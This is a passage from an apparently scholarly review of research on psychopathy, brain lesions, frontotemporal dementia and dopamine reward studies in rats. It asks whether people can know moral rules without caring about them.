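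The researchers also analyzed the four groups of checklist items separately. Men with high scores for charm, lying and manipulation said they would make more of the sacrifices. They also tended to rate the sacrifices as more acceptable. Only the first link was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size. The men with the highest affective scores, whose assessors thought they had the least remorse and empathy, were less willing to sacrifice anyone and found it less acceptable, which is the opposite of what a theory based on missing empathy predicts. This link was weak until the researchers adjusted for the other groups of items.

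A gap between judgement and choice wouldn't be unique to psychopaths. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review by Gawronski and Ng, pools studies of the general public and finds that people follow moral norms less closely when they say what they would do than when they say what is acceptable.

Gawronski and Ng also explain why an ordinary trolley dilemma is hard to interpret. A person who agrees to push the man may be counting lives, but she may also care little about the rule against killing, or prefer acting to doing nothing. Their CNI model uses four versions of each story, which vary whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action and whether the action does more good than harm. From a person's answers to all the versions, researchers can estimate separately how much she responds to consequences, how much she responds to norms, and how strongly she prefers not to act.

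In *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* (2021), Luke and Gawronski applied this method to 337 Americans recruited online. They found evidence that people with more psychopathic traits have both unusual standards of their own and a mistaken idea of what society considers right. The unusual standards are what we would expect of people who don't care. The mistaken idea suggests a gap in knowledge, since predicting what others will condemn is one of the more basic ways of knowing a value. But it could have a simpler cause. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with lax standards may guess that society's are lax too.

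### Accidents and fear

Young and colleagues found a difference in moral judgement between 20 psychopaths and 25 other inmates of similar age and intelligence, all of whom had taken the full PCL-R assessment. Participants read 48 short stories. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" in a friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. Other participants read versions in which Grace believes the powder is poison but it is really sugar, or in which she is right about what it is. All participants rated what she did from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

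The two groups gave almost identical ratings to deliberate harm (1.37 from the psychopaths and 1.40 from the others), to failed attempts at harm (2.40 and 2.41) and to harmless acts. The psychopaths were more lenient about accidents, with an average rating of 4.63 compared with 3.84, and were more lenient in 37 of the 48 stories. Young and colleagues attribute this to a weaker response to the victim's suffering. Most people blame Grace a little because her friend is dead, even though they know she meant no harm. On this account, a psychopath considers only what she meant to do.

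The difference is only just statistically significant, and the 19 inmates with intermediate scores rated accidents much as the non-psychopaths did. It is also unclear which group is mistaken. If Grace had no way of knowing that the powder was poison, many people would say on reflection that she deserves no blame. The psychopaths may have reached a defensible verdict because their feelings didn't interfere. Even so, their leniency would show that a lack of feeling can change moral judgement as well as conduct.

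Other researchers argue that trolley dilemmas miss the cases that psychopaths understand least. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, a 2015 paper by Cardinale and Marsh, separates judgements about hurting people physically from judgements about distressing them. Physical harm is easy to condemn by following a rule, but responding to the other person's fear may help someone see what is wrong with a threat that causes no injury. Cardinale and Marsh report that psychopathy did affect judgements about causing distress, and that participants with many psychopathic traits were also more likely to admit to threatening and bullying people.

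### Reading other people's minds

A psychopath who misjudges threats might fail to notice fear, or might notice it and not care. Hauser and colleagues describe research that helps distinguish these possibilities. People with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as anyone when a task tells them to take someone else's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't. It seems they can take another person's perspective but, unlike most people, don't do so automatically.

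The confidence trickster's uneven knowledge of people could have the same cause, if he takes their perspective only when he wants something from them. His knowledge could still look complete when a researcher tests it directly, because being tested gives him a reason to pay attention.

This could also explain why questionnaires find so little wrong with psychopaths' moral judgment. Almost every moral test states what is at stake and asks for a verdict. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to notice for themselves that a remark has hurt someone. If psychopaths mostly fail to notice such things, their moral knowledge is worse in practice than on tests, though from a lack of interest rather than an inability to understand.

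### Whether they know, care or differ at all

The simplest account of this evidence, given in the title of Cima's paper, is that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge but lack concern. The forced-choice task, the small correlations in the meta-analysis and the normal results on explicit tests of perspective-taking all support the claim about knowledge. Marshall and colleagues, who quote an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music", think this account is a real possibility.

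That remark fits a rival account equally well, in which psychopaths resemble the tone-deaf music scholar. On this account, a child who isn't troubled by other people's distress never properly learns why causing it is wrong. He picks up the rules from other people's reactions, as Levy suggests, and becomes an adult who can recite them without understanding their point. This account also fits the leniency towards accidents, the results on causing distress and the distorted picture of society's standards. We would expect psychopaths to have trouble in these areas, since the rules give less guidance there than they do about murder.

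The two accounts differ over whether psychopaths can be held responsible for their crimes. Levy argued in 2008 that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires. Marshall and colleagues reply that their own results give little support to the idea that psychopaths reason abnormally about moral problems, and so raise doubts about excusing psychopaths. Cima and colleagues suggest that courts should ask whether an offender acted "caringly" as well as knowingly.

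The choice between the two accounts matters less for the argument from humans than it does in court. On both accounts, psychopaths can state moral rules and apply them to most new cases, yet remain largely unmoved. The accounts disagree about whether psychopaths have the highest grade of knowledge, an understanding of why the rules matter. If the second account is right, they lack that understanding, so they don't show that a person can have it and still not care.

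A third account is more damaging because it denies that psychopathy is a moral disorder. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed the research in 2020 and found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of deficits in moral judgement. The blog Ethical Psychology reproduces this quotation from a paper by their critics. The philosopher David Sackris goes further, arguing that the brain has no separate faculty of moral judgement for psychopathy to impair selectively.

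Luke, Neumann and Gawronski object that the 2020 review considered only traditional dilemmas, which mix up several influences on people's answers. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, they studied 443 people with the CNI method, which separates these influences. People with more psychopathic traits answered substantially differently from others, mainly because they conformed less to moral norms. But the participants came from an online panel, so the finding may not apply to prisoners with a PCL-R score of 30.

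Brain imaging hasn't consistently linked psychopathy to the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Several theories attribute psychopathy to this region, partly because some patients with damage there behave in similar ways. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 imaging studies that had looked for such a link. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4 percent were not significant. Chance alone would make about 5 percent of tests significant, so some of the positive results may reflect real effects, but they were scattered across the region. The review covered only this part of the brain, and a person's indifference could depend on circuits elsewhere.

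If the sceptics are right only about moral judgement, they have helped Cima's case, because the argument from humans needs both normal judgement and a lack of concern. They would undermine the argument if assessors' ratings of remorse and empathy also turned out to be poor measures of concern, and there is some reason to worry about this. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which psychopathic people found moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people did, but among their own 60 offenders, the total psychopathy score was not linked to how unpleasant they found the decisions.

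Ratings of how it feels to decide about an imaginary trolley are weak evidence for or against moral concern. The cortisol test is not much better, since it measures how a man responds to his own stress. To find out whether he cares about others, researchers would have to let him sacrifice something to help a stranger when he was confident that neither his assessor nor the parole board would ever know.

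## Loss of moral concern after brain damage and dementia

When an adult changes after a brain injury or early in a dementia, researchers can compare him with the person he used to be. They can't usually do this with a psychopath, because psychopathy usually appears in childhood. The adult patient learned his society's values in the ordinary way and may have lived by them for decades. If he then stops caring about other people but can still explain right and wrong, his knowledge is probably more than a set of moral judgments copied from others.

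### The case of EVR

The best-known patient of this kind is a man whom researchers first called EVR and later Elliot. He kept the accounts of a house-building firm, and had a wife and children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, and the operation left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. According to Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, he was then late so often, and so disorganised, that he lost his job. The paper also reports that he lost his savings in a bad business partnership, his marriage ended, and he couldn't keep any of the jobs he found afterwards. Schneider and Koenigs's *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* adds that he eventually had to move in with his parents.

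The neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio first reported the case in 1985 and called his condition "acquired sociopathy". He did as well as or better than other people on tests of intelligence and memory, and Eslinger and Damasio judged his grasp of social and financial questions clearly above average.

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost the social knowledge that he no longer seemed to use. They asked him to think of ways to deal with an awkward situation, such as having broken something that belonged to his wife, to predict the consequences of an act, and to work out how a character could reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. He also had to choose the cartoon panel that showed what would probably happen next, and to reason about moral dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's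 life. He performed normally or better on all five tasks. But Damasio later recalled that in one session, after listing plenty of sensible options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

These results suggest that EVR could still state social rules, predict how people would react and reason about unfamiliar cases. It is less clear that he had stopped caring about other people. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than anyone else, so the loss of his savings may show a loss of prudence rather than of moral concern. The better evidence that he had stopped caring comes from his flat emotions, and from relatives of similar patients, who describe the patients as lacking empathy and guilt.

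Acquired sociopathy is also rare. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) reports a search of the medical literature going back to the nineteenth century that found only 85 well-documented cases in people without dementia or mania. Of these, 48 had damage on both sides of the brain and 37 on one side only. Some other patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes showed no sign of sociopathy. EVR therefore shows what can happen after ventromedial damage, but he isn't typical of everyone who has it.

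### How somatic markers are supposed to work

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, tried to explain how someone with EVR's knowledge could make such bad decisions. He had noticed that patients like EVR showed little emotion in situations that would once have upset or pleased them. He proposed that the feelings they lacked normally help people choose.

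If a man lends money to a charming, unreliable friend and feels sick when he realises it is gone, then on Damasio's account his ventromedial cortex records a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it. The cortex stores only the means of reviving the feeling when the facts come up again, not the feeling itself or the facts, which are spread over many other areas.

Years later, another charming acquaintance offers the man a partnership. He remembers relevant facts and pictures how things might turn out. At about the same time, the ventromedial cortex activates the amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem, and his stomach tightens. Sometimes the brain represents this bodily change without the body actually changing. Either way, a bad feeling accompanies the imagined partnership. Damasio calls it a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. The man may notice it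 as a gut feeling, or it may bias his choice unconsciously. He can then drop the worst options quickly and reason carefully about the few that remain.

Without somatic markers, the options seem almost equally good, and the man has to compare every possible outcome by logic alone. Damasio says this is slow and error-prone, and thinks it explains how his patients decide. He regards random and impulsive choices as a related pattern.

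The main test of the idea is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks bring a profit in the long run and two bring a loss, but keeping an exact tally is too hard. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and their skin begins to conduct electricity slightly better, a sign of arousal, just before they draw from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't show this response.

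Dunn and Lawrence note that the case for somatic markers depends largely on this one task. People with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes can also do badly on it, though perhaps for different reasons. Schneider and Koenigs add that the hypothesis doesn't explain the false memories that some ventromedial patients produce, or why patients who feel so little guilt can be so quick to anger.

A more basic difficulty is that Damasio has given somatic markers several different roles. Linquist and Bartol count 38 possible versions of his hypothesis. Most readers assume that markers help people think of options and weigh them. But EVR did both well in the laboratory, so Linquist and Bartol think it more likely that markers act before or after deliberation. Markers may alert a person that he has a decision to make, in which case EVR may often have failed to notice that he had one. Or they may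 move a person to carry out what he has decided, in which case EVR could reach the right answer and not be moved to act on it.

Damasio's account also resembles Byrnes's idea that learned predictors connect concepts to innate responses. Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara think that the ventromedial cortex is needed for emotional responses to thoughts and memories, but not to things that are present and alarming in themselves. If they are right, ventromedial damage breaks the connection between ideas and the circuits that make some of them matter, rather than destroying a store of goals.

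### Changed answers to moral dilemmas

If concern contributes to moral judgement, people who have lost it should judge some cases differently. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides, all from injuries in adulthood. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A clinician who didn't know what the study was testing used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five of the six had severe impairments in all three. The study compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage in brain areas that researchers don't consider important for emotion.

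All participants answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. The groups didn't differ on non-moral questions or on impersonal dilemmas like the trolley switch. On personal dilemmas like the footbridge, the ventromedial patients' odds of saying yes to the action were about three times those of either comparison group.

The difference came entirely from 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas. The researchers called these 13 high-conflict because healthy people disagreed about them and took longer to answer. In one, a person must decide whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. In the other eight, the harmful act served no comparable purpose, such as when a parent could abandon a baby to avoid caring for it. All six patients rejected all eight acts.

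Koenigs's team suggests that the patients relied on rules they had learned before their injuries. Rules against hurting people for selfish reasons are enough to decide the eight easy cases. In the hard ones, a rule against harm conflicts with a rule in favour of saving the most lives, and the patients have no strong feeling to push them towards the rule against harm.

Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the dilemmas didn't set good consequences against a duty. They asked five professional philosophers to classify the dilemmas, and the philosophers found a real choice between utilitarian and non-utilitarian options in fewer than half of the personal ones. Kahane and Shackel also doubted that the patients were following familiar rules, since the best-known rule forbids harming people. In reply, Koenigs's team reanalysed the answers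 using the philosophers' classification. The patients chose the utilitarian option 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for healthy people and 49 percent for the other patients. Where the choice was between self-interest and duty, the first group accepted the selfish act 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for healthy people and 10 percent for the other patients, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

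The main result holds up, and several other teams have found the same pattern. The patients' rejection of selfish harm makes it hard to describe them as amoralists. But the questions all took the form "Would you…?", like those that Cima and colleagues put to psychopaths, so the answers mix what a patient thinks is right with what he imagines he would do.

The patients also differ from psychopaths in how they judge intentions. Young and colleagues found that psychopaths were lenient about accidents but judged failed attempts at harm as other people did. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which ventromedial patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts. If Grace tries to poison her friend but uses sugar by mistake, she seems less guilty to them because nothing bad happened. This is harder to explain by indifference alone, because condemning a failed murder requires giving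 weight to what someone else was thinking.

Games with real money give better evidence about concern, because generosity costs the player money. Ventromedial patients share less with anonymous partners than other people do and repay them less reliably. Giving money to an anonymous partner is close to the kind of unseen sacrifice that distinguishes caring about a value from only claiming to, although the researchers can see what the players do. In another game, the patients are more likely than other people to reject an unfair offer, even though refusing costs them money, so they still mind being treated unfairly, at least in the moment.

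### Misreading other people's emotions

In Saver and Damasio's results, EVR seemed to have kept all his social knowledge, but he had taken only the cartoon-prediction part of a four-part test of social intelligence. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), researchers gave shortened versions of all four parts to 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Most of the patients had been wounded by shrapnel or other projectiles in the Vietnam War.

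The ventromedial patients did significantly worse than the healthy volunteers, and the other patients didn't. Those with damage on both sides averaged 17.8 correct answers out of 37, compared with 24.6 for the volunteers. They had trouble matching drawings of faces, gestures and postures that expressed the same emotion and choosing the missing panel in a cartoon about people interacting. They did about as well as the volunteers on the part EVR had passed, and on one that asked what a phrase would mean when different people used it. EVR never took the two parts that these patients had trouble with.

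Other studies also suggest that ventromedial damage impairs some knowledge, particularly the knowledge of other people's feelings that morality depends on. Patients are poor at noticing that someone in a story has been embarrassed. They can work out what one person thinks another believes, but have trouble with what one person thinks another feels. Someone who can't tell that a remark has hurt a friend may know that hurting friends is wrong and still do it without realizing.

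Part of the problem may be attention. An eye-tracking study found that ventromedial patients look less at the eyes when they try to read faces, but recognise emotions better when told to look there. Psychopaths show a similar pattern, taking another person's perspective only if a task tells them to. In both groups, some of what looks like missing knowledge may be knowledge that people don't use unless prompted. But attention doesn't easily explain the ventromedial patients' trouble with emotions in written stories, so they have probably lost some understanding as well.

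### A tumour and a reversible change in conduct

Most brain injuries are permanent, which makes it hard to rule out other causes for a change in conduct, such as divorce or money trouble. A case that Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported in 2003 is unusual because the change reversed. A married schoolteacher with no known history of sexual interest in children began to collect child pornography, visit prostitutes and make sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife found out, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He could avoid prison by completing a treatment programme, but it expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients.

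The night before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex. After surgeons removed it, the urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme and eventually returned home. Some months later, his headaches returned and he was secretly collecting pornography. The tumour had grown back, and a second operation ended the behaviour.

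Throughout this period, he knew what he was doing was wrong. He went to some lengths to hide it, and told his doctors that his desire for pleasure had overridden his restraint. Burns and Swerdlow concluded that the tumour had damaged his impulse control but left his moral knowledge intact.

The timing makes it very likely that the tumour caused the change. It is less clear that the man stopped caring about the people he harmed. He could have hidden his behaviour out of shame, or only because he feared arrest. He described his restraint as overridden, which sounds more like weakness of will or compulsion than indifference, and either way he may still have cared. He had also been interested in pornography since his youth, so the tumour may have loosened his control over desires that were partly there already. The case is good evidence that conduct can change while moral knowledge doesn't, but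 it doesn't show clearly which part of caring was missing.

### Frontotemporal dementia

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia often looks more like a loss of concern. The frontal and temporal lobes gradually waste away, typically in late middle age. A person's character may change well before memory fails. A considerate husband may become rude, shoplift, or walk away while his wife is crying.

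In 2005, the neurologist Mario Mendez and his colleagues reviewed the records of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia and 28 with Alzheimer's disease. They found sociopathic behaviour, such as unwanted sexual advances, assaults and dangerous driving, in 16 of the frontotemporal patients and two of the Alzheimer's patients. The patients they interviewed knew that what they had done was wrong. They said they regretted it, but they did nothing to put it right and seemed unconcerned about the consequences. They had much less to gain from faking remorse than a fraudster on trial does.

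Mendez and two colleagues also tested moral judgement directly. Patients with frontotemporal dementia knew moral rules about as well as patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people, and judged impersonal dilemmas in much the same way, but they were more willing to push a man off the footbridge. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies with the same finding, which it attributes to weaker empathy making the idea of harming someone less unpleasant.

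A larger 2015 study by Madeleine Liljegren and her colleagues found that about 37 percent of patients with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia at a San Francisco clinic had begun to break the law during their illness, compared with about 8 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's usually damages memory and general knowledge much earlier than frontotemporal dementia does, so intellectual decline doesn't explain the difference.

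The disease is less precise than surgery, however, because it damages several regions at once. As it spreads, patients may also lose language, planning and general knowledge. A patient who still recites rules in the second year may not understand them in the sixth. So the best evidence for knowledge without concern comes from early in the illness, when doctors are also least certain of the diagnosis.

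### Lesion maps of new criminal behaviour

In 2017, Ryan Darby and his colleagues collected 17 published cases in which a person had begun to commit crimes after a brain lesion. They found no region that was damaged in all of them. Some lesions were in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal cortex, and others were in various parts of the temporal lobes.

Darby's team then used brain scans from a large group of healthy people to look for what the damaged sites had in common. For each site, they found the other regions whose activity normally rises and falls in step with it. All 17 sites were connected in this way to the same network. Lesions that cause four other neurological or psychiatric conditions had a different pattern of connections. The team found the network again in 23 more cases, in which the crimes probably began after the lesion but the timing was less certain.

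The network includes regions that people use to make moral judgements, weigh rewards and work out what others are thinking. It largely leaves out regions associated with self-control and empathy. This fits poorly with the simple view that injured people keep their knowledge and lose their fellow feeling. On that view, we would expect empathy regions to be prominent in the network, rather than regions for understanding other minds.

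In 2025, Isaiah Kletenik, Christopher Filley and their colleagues compared 17 people whose criminal behaviour began after a brain injury with a much larger group of patients who had other symptoms after brain injury. They estimated which bundles of nerve fibres each lesion had cut. Damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, which joins the front of the temporal lobe, near the amygdala, to the orbitofrontal cortex, was most closely associated with criminal behaviour. This fits Damasio's account well, because cutting that bundle could separate what a person knows about a situation from the feelings that usually go with it.

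Both maps rest on a small number of cases, many of which were noticed because they were remarkable. The connections were estimated from healthy people's brains, not measured in the patients. Crime is also a crude measure of concern. A man may assault someone because he misread a gesture, lost his temper or didn't care, and old case reports seldom include tests that would tell these apart. The maps are therefore better evidence of where the relevant circuits are than of whether knowledge survives when they fail.

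The lesions are evidence against a module for moral goals in a single patch of cortex, because they did not overlap in one place. They are easier to explain if caring depends on connections among several regions, any of which an injury can break.

### Injuries in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation. Researchers at the University of Iowa wanted to know what similar damage would do to someone who had not yet learned this, and in 1999 they described two young adults with prefrontal injuries from before the age of 16 months. The first, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The second, a 23-year-old man, had surgery for a tumour at three months. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with educated parents and well-adjusted siblings.

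When the girl was three, her parents noticed that punishment had little effect on her. By 14, she was stealing, lying and attacking people, and had to go into the first of several treatment centres. She later neglected her own baby's needs. The boy became unmotivated and prone to outbursts, and as an adult he stole, threatened people and fathered a child whom he didn't support. Neither expressed any guilt. The same research group had studied more than 25 patients who were injured as adults, and they generally didn't steal or commit violence.

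Both had normal intelligence, but unlike EVR, they had few ideas about how to resolve conflicts between people, often missed the main issue in a social dilemma, and paid little attention to how a decision would affect others. When asked about moral problems like Heinz's, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do.

The Iowa team's explanation follows from Damasio's theory. A child learns much of what she knows about right and wrong from praise, scolding and other people's distress. If her brain can't attach those experiences to the situations that produced them, she doesn't learn from them, even if her parents explain repeatedly. In the gambling task, both patients kept choosing the bad decks and had no warning response beforehand, although they responded normally to a sudden loud noise. Someone who suffers the same damage as an adult has already learned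 the lessons and can still recall them, at least when a psychologist asks.

In a later, larger Iowa study, Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) gave moral scenarios to people whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood and to people injured as adults. Those injured in childhood were more likely to approve of breaking rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, and people with psychopathy answered similarly. Those injured as adults rejected such selfish acts as firmly as healthy people did.

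The contrast suggests that people need some capacity for concern to acquire values in the ordinary way, and that they can lose it later without forgetting what they learned. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because the two patients in the 1999 study may have had broader problems than a lack of concern. Both also had trouble with tests of planning, and the woman had rarely finished her work at school. They seem to have lacked a general ability to learn from reward and punishment, of which concern for others is only a part.

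Other people learn values without sharing them. Many psychopaths pass moral tests that these two patients failed, perhaps because understanding people helps them get what they want. The historian of monasteries never cared about the rule against beef, but she learned it as an adult who already knew shame, loyalty and self-denial from her own life. Infancy may be the only time when a person has no existing concerns from which to work out someone else's.

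### Roskies's argument against internalism

Philosophers have seen EVR and patients like him as possible real-life amoralists, people who make moral judgements but aren't motivated by them. Adina Roskies used them in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) to argue against internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. She argues that ventromedial patients make ordinary moral judgements, since they use moral words correctly, give sensible reasons and reach mostly normal verdicts. Yet they often fail to act on those judgements, and their skin doesn't respond to emotionally charged pictures as other people's does, which she takes as a sign that the usual motivation is missing.

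Her examples are stronger than that of psychopaths in one respect. Hare could say that a psychopath uses "wrong" in inverted commas because he never learned another way to use it. But EVR presumably used the word sincerely for decades before his operation. To apply Hare's reply to him, an internalist would have to say that the operation changed the meaning of his moral words but not of his other words.

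Michael Cholbi questions whether the patients have moral beliefs. We normally judge what people believe partly by what they do, so a man who says he ought to keep his promises but never tries to is poor evidence that people can hold moral beliefs without being motivated by them. Roskies replied that the patients' speech and reasoning are good evidence of belief, and that it would be strange for the damage to destroy only their moral beliefs and spare the rest. But she assumes that moral beliefs are like other beliefs, which some internalists deny.

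Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine make a different objection. The tests mostly ask what an imaginary person should do, whereas internalism is about a person's judgement that she herself ought to do something now. To refute it, Roskies needs a patient who makes that judgement at the moment of action and isn't moved at all. Nobody has clearly shown that EVR was such a patient. Eslinger and Damasio noted in 1985 that laboratory problems present all the facts together, in words. In real life, the facts arrive at different times and through different senses, and a patient may never put them together. EVR might have missed an appointment without ever thinking that he ought to be on his way.

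This dispute depends on what somatic markers do. If they alert people to decisions, Kennett and Fine are probably right that EVR's moral judgements didn't occur when he needed them. If they move people to carry out decisions, Roskies has a better case. The missing skin response doesn't settle the dispute, since a person can act on a judgement without any measurable arousal.

Even if Roskies is right about the simplest form of internalism, EVR's case fits well with Michael Smith's version, which covers only practically rational people. EVR handled his money, his work and his own future as badly as his obligations. He kept making choices that were bad for him by his own earlier standards. This is independent evidence that he was irrational, so Roskies's complaint that Smith's claim is true by definition has less force.

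## Wanting, liking and expecting as separate processes

An injury like EVR's disrupts several abilities at once, so it can't show which part of his motivation failed. In rats, researchers can change one brain chemical or one bodily need at a time. Their experiments separate expecting, wanting and liking, which people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. A woman who says she is looking forward to a glass of wine may mean that she expects it to be good, that she feels drawn to it, or that she will enjoy drinking it. Usually all three are true, so she doesn't need to say which she means.

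The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have done the most to distinguish the three processes. They use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on an animal. It makes the smell of bread grab a person's attention and draw her towards the bakery. It usually comes in short bursts, when she meets such a cue or imagines the reward vividly. By "liking", they mean the pleasurable impact of the reward itself. Expecting is a learned prediction, such as that the smell means bread is nearby.

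Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to refer to basic processes that normally produce conscious desire and conscious pleasure but can also occur without them. A person's plan to learn Greek isn't "wanting" in this sense unless something about Greek also attracts her.

### How to measure each process in a rat

Most tests of reward measure pursuit. Researchers record how much a rat eats, which of two foods it picks, or how often it presses a lever to get food. For decades they also treated these results as a measure of pleasure, assuming that animals pursue things exactly as much as they enjoy them. Experiments interpreted this way could not show that the assumption was false.

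To measure "liking" separately, Berridge and Robinson implant a thin tube that leads into a rat's mouth, infuse a small amount of sweet or bitter liquid over a minute, film the rat's face from below and score the film in slow motion. Sweet liquids make rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Human babies make comparable faces at these tastes on the day they are born. The rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything, so the test works even on rats with no appetite.

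These faces are more than reflexes to sugar or bitterness, and seem to follow how the brain evaluates a taste. If a sweet taste has made a rat ill, the rat gapes at it the next time, and this learned change disappears when surgeons disconnect the front of the brain from the brainstem. Nobody can confirm that the rat consciously enjoys anything, and Berridge and Robinson don't claim to show that.

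Researchers infer what a rat expects from how it responds to a signal that has regularly come before some event. If a lever slides out of the wall just before sugar arrives in a dish, some rats learn to run to the dish, while others learn to run to the lever and nibble it. Both groups have learned that sugar follows the lever. The second group also treats the lever as attractive in itself, and that behaviour depends on dopamine.

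### Changing dopamine and changing pleasure

In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure, because animals stopped pursuing rewards when a drug blocked its effects. Rats starved with food in front of them after a toxin destroyed nearly all their dopamine neurons, although they could still walk, chew and swallow. The natural explanation was that food no longer tasted good to them.

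Berridge and Robinson tested this explanation on 12 rats that ate nothing voluntarily for more than two weeks after the toxin and had to be tube-fed to survive. These rats made about as many "liking" reactions to sugar water as healthy rats did, and both groups made more when it was sweeter. Three of the 12 had lost over 99 percent of the dopamine in both the upper striatum and the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower striatum. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a slight loss of pleasure, but a slight loss wouldn't explain why an animal starves.

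The rats' facial reactions might still have been brainstem reflexes, cut off from a forebrain that no longer enjoyed anything. To test this, the researchers gave the rats a new, pleasant taste and then an injection that made them ill. The rats came to gape at the taste, as healthy rats do, which they couldn't have done if the forebrain had lost control of their faces. The result also means that this kind of learning doesn't need dopamine, although other kinds may.

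Raising dopamine increases pursuit but has no clear effect on pleasure. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats with an electrode, the rats ate eagerly while the current was on. Yet their faces showed no extra pleasure in the food and, if anything, more disgust. The current also excites many systems besides dopamine, so this experiment alone can't isolate dopamine's effect. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies in which more specific increases in dopamine made animals run faster towards sweet food and work harder for it, again without reliably changing "liking".

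Researchers can increase pleasure by acting on other chemicals. Morphine injected into the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, makes rats lick more eagerly at sweet tastes. The most effective sites are small "hotspots", one of which occupies the front half of the inner shell. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes another in a neighbouring region. The experimenters injected each side of the brain with a fifth of a microlitre of fluid containing an opioid drug, one of two other active substances or nothing active, and filmed the rats' reactions to weak sugar water about 25 minutes later. The drugs amplified "liking" for the same sugar. In most such cases the rats also eat more, so opioids aren't a clean example of more pleasure without more pursuit. The dopamine-depleted rats are the better example of "liking" without "wanting".

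Not every measure of pleasure matches the rats' facial reactions. Rats lick from a spout in bursts, which get shorter if the experimenter dilutes the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs blocking one type of dopamine receptor also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives the reply from defenders of the facial method, which is that a rat has to approach the spout and keep drinking, so its licking depends on "wanting" as well as "liking". That is plausible, but it assumes that the face is the purer measure, which is one of the things the critics doubt.

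Other critics agree that dopamine isn't pleasure but question whether it is attraction. *Putting desire on a budget* cites work by John Salamone and his colleagues in which changing rats' dopamine didn't change which of two foods they preferred when both were freely available. Dopamine mattered only when the preferred food took work to get, and rats with more dopamine then worked harder for it. On this view, dopamine governs how much effort an animal will make. Both sides agree that an animal can pursue a reward more or less while its pleasure in it stays much the same.

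### The Dead Sea salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether an animal's motivation could reverse while its expectations stayed the same, which none of these experiments did. (This is Mike Robinson, a colleague of Berridge's, not Terry Robinson.) The researchers used salt because almost no laboratory rat has ever been short of it, so they could put adult rats into a bodily state that was new to them.

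The researchers first taught 12 rats what two levers predicted. One lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

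After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again but delivered no liquid, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it, grasped it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the third.

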